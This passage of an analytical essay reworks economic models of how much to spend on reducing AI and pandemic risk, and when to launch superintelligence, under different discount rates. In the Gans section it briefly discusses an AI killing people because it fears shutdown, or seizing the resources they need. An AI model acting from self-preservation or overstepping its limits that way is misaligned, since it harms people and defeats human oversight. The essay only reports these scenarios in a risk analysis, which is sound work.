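The weakest input is the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it fully, and offer a thought experiment instead. They imagine an enormous number of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 but differ in everything we are unsure about, with each possibility as common as the evidence suggests. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and call this a low bar.

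The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. A reader could imagine the same worlds and conclude that the package would prevent catastrophe in one in ten thousand, a 0.01-point cut in risk. The next table gives the benefit divided by the cost for that cut, for the 0.1-point cut, and for the 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate. In every case, the catastrophe is ten years away.

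| Cut in risk | 0% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 points | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.1 |

The sceptic in the top row rejects the package even without discounting, because the benefit is only $127 billion, but the optimist in the bottom row accepts it at any official rate. Moving from 3% to 7% changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.5, while the two views of the package differ by a factor of 50.

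A high discount rate does mean that smaller doubts are enough to reject the package. With no discounting, a sceptic has to lower the 0.1-point estimate by more than two thirds to reject it, compared with two fifths at a 7% rate.

Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for pandemics, which doesn't rely on guesses about unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a risk of about 1% a year. If the biological measures lowered that to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost. Because both the costs and benefits recur every year, the discount rate hardly matters either.

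That argument applies to nearly all of the package's cost, but not to the AI spending, because there has been no AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19 from which to estimate a frequency. The AI spending is small enough that a tiny reduction in risk would justify it, but the evidence that it would achieve one is the weakest in the package.

Ord raised several of these problems in comments on the version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that Shulman and Thornley posted online in 2023. He noted that analysts usually disapprove of basing large funding decisions on speculative estimates, and that a government can fund parts of the package separately. If the whole package only just passes a cost-benefit test, some parts probably fail it, and a government following the rules would fund a smaller programme.

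The result also depends on the country. Britain has about a fifth of the American population, and Ord thought its official value for a life was also about a fifth as high, so the same package would do about 25 times worse there. Even if it did only half that much worse, it would fail at a discount rate of zero.

Thornley replied that the inputs were deliberately cautious and that countries could share the cost. He then added a paragraph with less cautious figures. With a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, the higher VSL by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

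### Why not appeal to future generations?

A longtermist could calculate a much larger benefit by counting everyone who might live in the future if humanity avoids catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think this argument "overshoots" as a guide for democratic governments. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be justified by a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

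Shulman and Thornley describe what a government that took this seriously might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents stay permanently cut off from the world, ready to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and sustain it.

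They recommend that longtermists ask governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because the most effective measures pass the test and each further measure reduces risk by less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of spread removes half a percentage point of risk if it comes first, but only a quarter of a point if better detection has already halved the chance that spread leads to catastrophe.

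Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would set spending on these by what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not press governments to go beyond what citizens will support.

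The cost-benefit argument is also less sensitive to the discount rate than the longtermist argument, because most of the value in it belongs to people who are already alive. The longtermist argument depends mostly on value that lies centuries away, and even a 1% rate removes nearly all of that value.

### Ord's reply

Ord agreed that concern for people alive today could justify substantial spending, though he doubted it could justify quite as much as Shulman and Thornley thought. He disagreed that appealing to more than this concern must justify too much spending. Many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad without adding up the value of trillions of future lives. For example, someone might feel bound by a partnership that goes back 10,000 generations and not want their own generation to break it. Ord would call that person a longtermist, though his argument doesn't depend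 on the label.

Caring equally about people in every century also doesn't require unlimited sacrifice. Many people believe that everyone matters equally wherever they were born, but still think there are limits to what a government may take from its citizens to help foreigners. Ord's own proposal in his book *The Precipice* was fairly restrained. He suggested that 1% of world output might be a good long-term target for spending on existential risk.

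Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but objected that they give governments no way to decide how much to spend. Unlike those arguments, cost-benefit analysis gives the reduction in risk needed to justify each $1 billion a measure costs. On the chapter's inputs, the required reduction is about 0.8 in a million with no discounting, and 1.5 in a million at a 7% discount rate if the catastrophe is ten years away.

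Ord also objected that cost-benefit arguments carry some weight with civil servants who have to apply official tests, but little with voters or elected politicians, and that many of the people who would benefit find the method boring or repellent. Concern for future generations can move people who are not persuaded by a benefit-cost ratio. Thornley did not object to appealing to that concern to win support for policies, provided that those policies would also pass a cost-benefit test.

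## How much to spend on reducing AI risk: Charles Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley assessed one package at one price, while Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, asked how much a country should spend on AI risk in total. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year for about a decade, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

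Jones starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and he relies more on the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending removes the risk.

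### How the model works

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for T years. Then AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. In the baseline case, T is 10, and the risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety.

Spending can remove at most half of that risk, with diminishing returns. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%.

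To value the lives at stake, Jones divides $10 million by average American consumption of $56,000 a year. Remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption to a typical 40-year-old with 40 years to live. Ten years from now that person will have only 30 years left, so the figure falls to 135. Jones then multiplies this figure by 0.99 for each year that passes, a discount rate of about 1%, which leaves 90% of it after a decade. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, could enter the model through this discount factor, though Jones thinks they are too small to change much.

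The best level of spending is the one at which a little more safety is worth exactly what it costs in lost consumption:

a × φ × p × β × V × e^(−ax) = 1/(1 − x)²

Here x is the share of GDP spent on safety, p is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, β is the discount factor over the whole period, and V is the value of remaining life. The effectiveness of spending, a, is 6.93 at baseline. The left side is the value of the lives saved by spending slightly more. It falls as x rises because the cheapest reductions in risk come first. The right side is the cost of that extra spending, which rises with x because losing money matters more to people when they have less. The square comes from setting η to 2.

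If the left side is less than 1 when x is zero, even the first dollar is wasted and it is best to spend nothing. At baseline, the left side is 4.2 when x is zero, and the two sides become equal when x is 15.8%, which is almost $5 trillion a year at the present size of the American economy.

### Jones's results

Jones changed one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
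|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

Discounting accounts for little of the fall to 10.2% when the danger is 20 years away. The country has twice as long to spend, so it needs to spend less each year, and people who are 40 now will have fewer years left to lose by then.

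Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, such as a risk between 0% and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of runs it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing. Jones kept the discount factor at 0.99 in every run, so the results of zero came from other inputs, mainly a low risk or spending that does little to reduce it. When he widened the range of risks to 0–10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs where it was best to spend nothing fell to 13%.

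Successive versions of the paper differ mostly in wording. In the January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP "is optimal" in most scenarios, and by March he had changed this to "can be justified". In the chapter that the National Bureau of Economic Research has since published, he writes of risks over "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade, and reaches the same conclusion. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he said he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

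### Rerunning the model at 7%

At 7% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps 51% of its weight instead of 90%. Making only that change in Jones's equation lowers the best spending from 15.8% of GDP to 9.6%. The 9.6% figure is a new calculation, not one of Jones's results. It holds the value of remaining life fixed because the $10 million figure comes from what people pay for safety, which already reflects how much they discount their own later years.

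Even after a cut of two fifths, the recommended spending is far above anything a government has considered. The discount rate would have to reach nearly 17% to bring it down to zero. But if the risk is only 0.1%, the best amount to spend is zero even at Jones's original discount rate.

The discount rate matters more when the danger is further away or the case for spending is weaker. If the danger is 20 years away, raising it from Jones's rate to 7% lowers spending from 10.2% to 3.0%. If the risk is 0.5%, the same change lowers spending from 8.3% to 1.9%. For risks between 0.24% and 0.42%, whether to spend anything depends on the discount rate.

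### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

All of these percentages look too high when checked against Jones's own inputs. A year's GDP is about $86,000 a person. Spending all of it would lower the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. Yet in the baseline answer, the country spends more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade, or about $136,000 a person, to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 before any discounting.

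The mismatch arises because the March 2025 equation weighs the benefit of ten years of spending against only one year of lost consumption. The next table counts the cost in all ten years and discounts later costs at the same rate as the benefits. Jones published the figures for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% in the first column of results. The rest are new calculations.

| Risk without spending | Jones's equation, 1% rate | Jones's equation, 7% rate | Ten years of cost, 1% rate | Ten years of cost, 7% rate |
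|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 1.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 17.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 26.7% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 16.3% | 12.7% |

With the full cost included, a 1% risk no longer justifies any spending at the baseline effectiveness, whatever the discount rate, although Jones presents 1% as a conservative figure that is already enough. The risk has to be above 2.3% at his discount rate, or 3.2% at a 7% discount rate. His conclusion could still hold, because the survey of AI researchers he cites had median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

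With the correction, the discount rate matters less, because a higher rate shrinks later costs as well as the benefit. Raising the rate from 1% to 7% increases the minimum risk that justifies spending by a factor of 1.4. By comparison, when the risk rises from 1% to 10%, recommended spending goes from nothing to at least an eighth of GDP.

A break-even calculation does not need Jones's assumptions about effectiveness. Suppose the United States spent 1% of GDP, about $310 billion, every year for ten years, and the benefit were the lives of 340 million Americans at $7.5 million each, the lower value Jones uses for people ten years older. The programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.13 percentage points at Jones's discount rate, or by 0.18 points at 7%. If the risk were 1%, the programme would have to remove between an eighth and a fifth of it. If the risk were 0.1%, the programme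 could not pay for itself at any discount rate, even by removing all of the risk.

### Why growth need not shrink the stakes

Discounting deaths at 7% is a severe test, because much of an ordinary discount rate is growth discounting (ηg), which need not apply to lives. Richer people will pay more to avoid a given risk of death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises over time, which counteracts the fall in the discount factor.

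Let ε be the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If income grows at g, the VSL grows at about εg. Discounting a future life at ρ + ηg, while letting its dollar value grow at εg, gives a net rate of

ρ + (η − ε)g

The next table uses a ρ of 1% and an η of 2. It compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with growth of 20%, which some economists think advanced AI could produce.

| ε | Net rate at 2% growth | Weight after ten years | Net rate at 20% growth | Weight after ten years |
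|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (VSL fixed) | 5% | 0.61 | 41% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.74 | 21% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.91 | 1% | 0.91 |

The choice of ε matters far more over a decade of AI-driven boom than over a decade of ordinary growth, when its effect is modest. An analyst who kept the VSL at $10 million while discounting for 20% growth would reduce the value placed on everyone's lives by 97% within ten years, because those people were expected to become richer.

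Economic theory suggests that this is a mistake. In the standard model, the VSL is the wellbeing a person gets from being alive, divided by the wellbeing they get from an extra dollar. Growth reduces the wellbeing from an extra dollar, which is the reason for growth discounting, but this also raises the VSL in proportion, so the two effects cancel. Growth also slightly increases the wellbeing a person gets from being alive, so ε should be slightly higher than η and the net rate slightly lower than ρ. The British Treasury leaves growth out of its discount rate for health for much the same reason.

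The evidence on ε fits less neatly with an η of 2. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life*, which compares estimates from many countries, puts ε at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere, with higher values for poorer populations. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use 1, so that if GDP per head rises by 2% a year, the VSL does too. To test how much the choice of ε matters when adapting a VSL from one country to another, it suggests trying 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

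Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out the inconsistency when discussing Jones's work at a conference. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, an ε between 0.5 and 1 implies an η of about 0.3 to 0.8, well below the 2 that Jones assumes. Either choice gives a net rate near ρ if both numbers come from the same account of how people value money. A lower η would also raise the recommended spending, since people would mind the lost consumption less. At an η of 0.5, Jones's original equation gives 19.3% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

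In practice, officials may well mix the two. An agency could combine an η of 2 from studies of saving with the OECD's ε of 1 and get a 21% discount rate during an AI boom. Nobody has good evidence against that ε either. Ten years of 20% growth would make Americans six times richer, and no study has observed what people that rich would pay for safety. So someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth for a decade before it becomes dangerous can't ignore the discount rate, even if the danger is near.

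The difference between discounting money and discounting lives matters much more over centuries. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh accepts discount rates of 3% to 5% for income streams, but points out that discounting lives at 5% would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all eight billion people alive today. Jones's result, which Leigh also uses, avoids this problem by leaving out future people.

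### Would the money do anything?

Jones has no data on how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes. His baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is a guess, and his random runs vary that figure from 0% to 99%. He acknowledges that the best amount to spend would be zero if either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth of its baseline value.

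The justification for the first few billion dollars of a large programme differs from the justification for the last few. In Jones's formula, spending 1% of GDP for a decade lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion in total would cut it by at least 0.1 points, which makes each dollar more than 20 times as effective, although most of their money goes to pandemics. If Jones's formula is too pessimistic about early spending, a moderate programme could be worth its cost even at a 1% risk. That would not justify spending trillions, because nobody has shown that there are enough useful projects to fund. In slides from August 2025, Jones asks for a smaller amount that is easier to defend, about $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP. To break even on the calculation above, that spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.04 points at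 his discount rate and 0.06 points at 7%.

The economist Justin Wolfers (2026), who brought Jones's argument to a wider audience, compares AI safety to airbags in *Behind Every Number is a Person*. He writes that Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion at $10 million each, and that nobody considers airbags opposed to driving. He cites Jones for the view that the country could conservatively spend 1% of GDP on AI safety.

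The airbag comparison is a good explanation of why a small chance of disaster can justify large spending. But airbags are an easy case because researchers can tell from crash records how many lives they save. If airbags saved 500 lives a year instead of 5,000, they would be worth less than they cost. Estimates of what AI safety spending would achieve are uncertain by much more than a factor of ten, so the comparison doesn't establish that 1% of GDP is a conservative amount.

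Lashkari makes a similar complaint about the comparison with COVID-19. The pandemic was visibly killing people, and the cost of staying at home was fairly clear. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less obvious what a government would get for its money. Lashkari also compares AI with climate change, where trends are easier to predict and the disasters are more concrete. The United States still spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing climate change, so spending 1% on AI risk would match that effort.

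Uncertainty about the probability can also favour spending more. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means planning for the worst probability that seems credible when no single estimate is reliable. An ambiguity-averse government might plan for a 10% risk from AI instead of 1%. But to be consistent, it would also need to plan for the possibility that its safety spending achieves little.

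### Is everyone's death worth the sum of the deaths?

Jones calculates the loss from extinction by adding up the value of individual lives. Judith Chevalier, a Yale economist, finds his main conclusion hard to dispute but doubts that we can use a VSL derived from car and aeroplane safety to estimate what society would pay to prevent extinction. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she looks instead at what the United States pays for protection against asteroids.

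NASA has tracked asteroids for decades and in 2022 knocked one off its path. Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid wiping out all or much of the American population at about 2.4 in a million a year, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, that would reduce the risk by 12 in a million and save about 4,000 lives on average, for a total cost of roughly $3 billion. The spending therefore implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

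If $750,000 were the right value, Jones's original equation would recommend no spending on a 1% AI risk at any discount rate. But what a government spends is weak evidence of what its citizens value. In a 2023 Pew poll, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. Chevalier suggests that people may care a lot about extinction but struggle to judge whether politicians are spending enough on very small risks. This would be even harder for AI, because its risk can't be calculated from orbits and past impacts as an asteroid's can.

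Countries may also underspend because they hope others will pay. A country can vaccinate its own citizens first, but protection against extinction helps everyone, including countries that contributed nothing. European governments spend about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States, and most countries spend almost nothing. American spending on AI safety would also protect the rest of the world. Valuing all eight billion people at the OECD's global average of $2.7 million each would make the benefit about six times as large as counting only Americans at $10 million each.

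Adding up deaths could also undervalue extinction on the moral views Ord described that treat the end of humanity as especially bad. Lashkari points to losses that no count of deaths would include, such as a few people or companies gaining permanent control of the economy and the state. There is no obvious way to value those losses using the VSL.

### When safety means slowing down

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that spending may not be able to reduce the risk. He argues that the only known way to deal with a superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also sees this as a reason for optimism, because the usual explanation for why an AI would kill people is that it feared they would shut it down. If people find it too useful even to slow down, he argues, they are no threat to it, and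 it has no reason to harm them.

AI could also cause a catastrophe without acting in self-defence. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes an AI that isn't hostile to people but, in pursuing some other goal, takes the energy and materials they need. Half of Jones's concern is about people using AI to do harm, perhaps by designing a virus, and Gans agrees that this deserves more attention. Shulman and Thornley's package shows that protecting people against engineered viruses doesn't require slowing AI.

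Gans makes a stronger point about cost. Jones treats income as given, so his model includes the cost of hiring researchers but not what people would lose by going without a more capable AI for several years. Lashkari notes that most of the leading proposals for reducing AI risk would affect how fast companies develop AI, which makes it hard to separate safety spending from a slowdown. Jones's own list of possible measures includes slowing down, concentrating on narrower systems for uses such as medical research, and taxing AI chips to pay for safety work. A delay would postpone any improvements AI brings to health and incomes, and the value of having those benefits sooner depends on the discount rate in a way that the cost of a research programme doesn't.

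Wolfers's producer asked him whether a safer AI would work as well as a less safe one, the way a car drives just as well with airbags. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers 2026), he responds to worries about slowing AI by saying to "count the zeros". He compares American investment in AI, which amounts to a year or two of economic growth, with the technology's possible gains and losses, which run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Counting only people who are alive is enough to reach quadrillions, since eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. Discounted at 7% a year, a loss of that size ten years away is still worth $41 quadrillion today. Reaching quintillions requires counting something more, such as future generations or centuries of AI-driven growth, and most of that value disappears at an ordinary discount rate.

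## When to build superintelligence: a decision in which the discount rate matters

If a slowdown postpones the benefits of advanced AI, some people will die waiting for them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI far more capable than humans, tries to weigh those deaths against the danger. He takes the present-people view and asks when it would be best to launch such a system. The discount rate changes his answer a great deal, even though the catastrophe he considers would happen on the day of the launch.

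### A risk today against centuries of life

Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the risk of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

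This calculation gives the nine-hundredth year of someone's life as much weight as next year. To add discounting, let m0 be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40), m1 the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and ρ pure time preference. A life with a constant yearly risk of death m is then worth 1/(m + ρ) years, and launching at once is better than never launching if the risk is below

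1 − (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ)

The first row of the table gives Bostrom's result. The other rows are new calculations from his inputs.

| ρ | Value of remaining life without a launch | Value after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1% | 29 years | 93 years | 69% |
| 3% | 18 years | 33 years | 44% |
| 7% | 11 years | 14 years | 26% |

A catastrophe at launch would be immediate, so its discount factor is 1 at any discount rate. But the benefits of launching are spread over centuries, so a high rate reduces their present value and makes a planner more cautious about launching.

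The 7% row is an extreme test, because economists rarely put the rate of pure time preference (ρ) above 3%. Bostrom discounts only for pure time preference, since the model already includes the chance of dying first. The highest acceptable risk is 81% at the British Treasury's rate of 0.5% and 61% at Nordhaus's 1.5%.

Whether the discount rate, ρ, affects the decision depends on how dangerous someone thinks the launch is. A person who puts the risk at 10% would launch at any ρ below about 22%. At a risk of 50%, they would launch only if ρ were below 2.4%. At 95%, they would not launch even with a ρ of 0.06%.

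Discounting also makes the result depend less on the figure of 1,400 years, which some readers found arbitrary. With no discounting, the highest acceptable risk is 60% if success brings a life expectancy of 100 years and 80% if it brings 200. At a 3% discount rate, those limits are 27% and 36%, and even immortality would raise the limit only to 45%.

On the other hand, discounting widens the disagreement between old and young. Without discounting, someone with 10 years left would accept a 99% risk, and someone with 60 years left would accept 96%. At a 3% discount rate, those figures fall to 76% and 34%.

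### How long to wait

In practice, nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom's second model lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

where r is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If r is zero, this is the same as the limit above. A higher ρ lowers the risk that is acceptable at launch, so it lengthens the wait. The table gives Bostrom's results for several starting points.

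| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait, ρ = 0% | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 50 years | 76 years | 103 years |

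The discount rate matters most when safety research is slow. If research halves the risk every year, a world facing a 50% risk should wait about four years to launch at any of these rates. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the same world should launch at once if it doesn't discount the future, but wait 29 years if it discounts at 3%. The speed of safety research and the initial risk matter just as much as the discount rate. With research this slow and a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 20% instead of 50% eliminates the 29-year wait.

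These waits end long before superintelligence is safe. When research removes 10% of the risk each year, the formula allows a launch once the chance that it would kill everyone has fallen to 19% with no discounting, or 15% with a 3% discount rate.

The analysis so far assumes that life after the launch is longer but no better. If it is also better, waiting delays the improvement, and a high discount rate makes people less willing to wait. Bostrom finds that discounting can then bring the launch forward. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and life becomes twice as good after a successful launch. The best wait is then 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%.

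Bostrom attributes this reversal to a large enough improvement in the quality of life, but in his formulas it also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. A higher ρ brings the launch forward if r, multiplied by the proportional improvement in quality, is more than m0 − m1, which is about 2.4%. If life becomes twice as good, the risk must be falling by more than about 2.4% a year. If life becomes ten times as good, 0.3% a year is enough. When the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, and quality doubles, raising ρ from 1.5% to 5% still delays the launch, from 22 years to 31.

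A more detailed version of the model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can study the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, ρ is 3%, the system is five years away, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. The best pause once the system exists is then 1.3 years.

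The discount rate ρ would matter more if medicine greatly reduced ordinary deaths before the launch. Few people would then die during the wait, and discounting would be one of the main reasons not to wait. Bostrom finds that such a breakthrough lengthens the best pause only moderately when ρ is 3%, but by more when it is 1.5%, especially if the risk is still high.

He also describes how discounting could turn a short pause into a permanent one. People often discount the next few days or weeks much more steeply than later periods. They may agree to a launch ten years away, then find the danger unacceptable when the day arrives, and postpone it again.

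### When the benefit is money

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much danger a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year it runs. With η at 1, it is best to run the AI for 40 years and then stop, accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2, it is best to stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%.

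To see the effect of ρ, suppose instead that society takes the whole risk at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year forever rather than 2%. Suppose also that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption and that the population stays constant. The table, a new calculation, shows the highest risk worth taking.

| ρ | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% |
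| 3% | 29% | 5.5% |
| 7% | 15% | 5.6% |

When η is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Most of the benefit from faster growth then lies far in the future, and raising ρ from 1% to 7% cuts the acceptable risk by more than two thirds. When η is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. AI gets people close to the ceiling sooner, but ordinary growth would have got them there eventually, so most of the benefit comes in the first few decades. A higher ρ then makes the gamble slightly more attractive, because it gives less weight to the distant centuries in which people would have been rich anyway. At a ρ of 1%, the acceptable risk differs by a factor of 14 between the two values of η.

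Jones found that people would accept much more danger if AI also reduced mortality, because they would then be risking lives to gain more years of life, not just more money. This is a large part of why Bostrom's limits are so much higher than those in the right-hand column.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious answer. Their planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, or certain extinction if it were at least 196 years away. The discount rate links these two limits. At the planner's 3% rate, compounded continuously, the discount factor for an event 196 years away is 0.0028, or 0.28%. If the tolerance for immediate risk stayed at 0.28%, certain extinction would have to be about 590 years away at a rate of 1%, but only 84 years away at 7%.

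Growiec and Prettner find that the planner may prefer to do without such an AI if its developers cannot reduce the risk of extinction to zero. This finding fails only under the assumption that wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer, as it does when η is 1. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely.

### Comparisons in which the discount rate cancels out

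Toby Ord points out that some choices about humanity's long-term future do not depend on how much we discount it. Let V be the discounted value of everything still to come. Removing a 2% risk of extinction this year adds 2% of V, and making every future year 1% better adds about 1% of V, so removing the risk is about twice as valuable. A higher discount rate makes V smaller and so reduces both benefits in the same proportion.

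The discount rate cancels out only if each option changes the value of every future year by the same percentage, starting now. Life extension does not do this, because it makes little difference next year, when most people would have survived anyway, and an enormous difference in 200 years, when everyone alive today would otherwise be dead. Economic growth does not either, because its effects build up over time. But if superintelligence made everyone's life twice as good from the first day without making it longer, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction would be 50% at every discount rate.

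Counting future people can also make the discount rate cancel out in Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose the population would stay constant either way, with fewer births if present people lived for centuries. A successful launch would then add nothing to the total number of years lived, so it would be worth risking extinction only if it made life better. If it made life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would again be 50%, whatever the discount rate. Someone who counts everyone equally could therefore ignore discounting if the only choice were now or never, but not if humanity could also wait.

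### Delays of millions of years

Bostrom is better known for arguments that give future people full weight. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying humanity's expansion into space by more than 10 million years, because the future could last for billions of years. If it lasts one billion, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, about as much as one percentage point of extra extinction risk would lose on average.

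Even a very small discount rate removes this result. Suppose that waiting lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, and that life before the launch is worth very little compared with life after it. The lower risk then justifies a delay of about 11,000 years at a discount rate of one in a million a year, 11 years at 0.1%, 13 months at 1%, and about four months at 3%. If life before the launch is half as good as life afterwards, these delays roughly double, but they remain far short of 10 million years. An extinction hazard has a similar effect, even without pure time preference.

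Discounting therefore affects the two moral views differently. Take a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, with life twice as good after a successful launch. If only people alive today count, launching at once is best at any discount rate from zero to 7%. If everyone counts and the population stays constant, a new calculation with Bostrom's method gives a best wait of 13 years at 7%, 29 years at 3%, 69 years at 1% and about 240 years at 0.1%. With no discounting, this second view gives no best date, because another year of safety research always lowers the risk and the delay loses nothing in an endless future.

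### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he is alarmed that Bostrom, an influential thinker on existential risk, would publish an argument for hurrying. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom says that he left the wider view for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström regards this as an excuse prepared in advance, and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

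Häggström is right that the omission matters. In the example above, it changes the best launch date by 29 years at a 3% discount rate. But one of the results he finds most shocking, that launching at once can be best even with a 95% chance of killing everyone, depends heavily on another assumption, that the future is not discounted. The result comes from a version in which life after the launch is no better than before. In that version, if safety research makes no progress, raising ρ from zero to 1.5% changes Bostrom's results from "launch" to "never".

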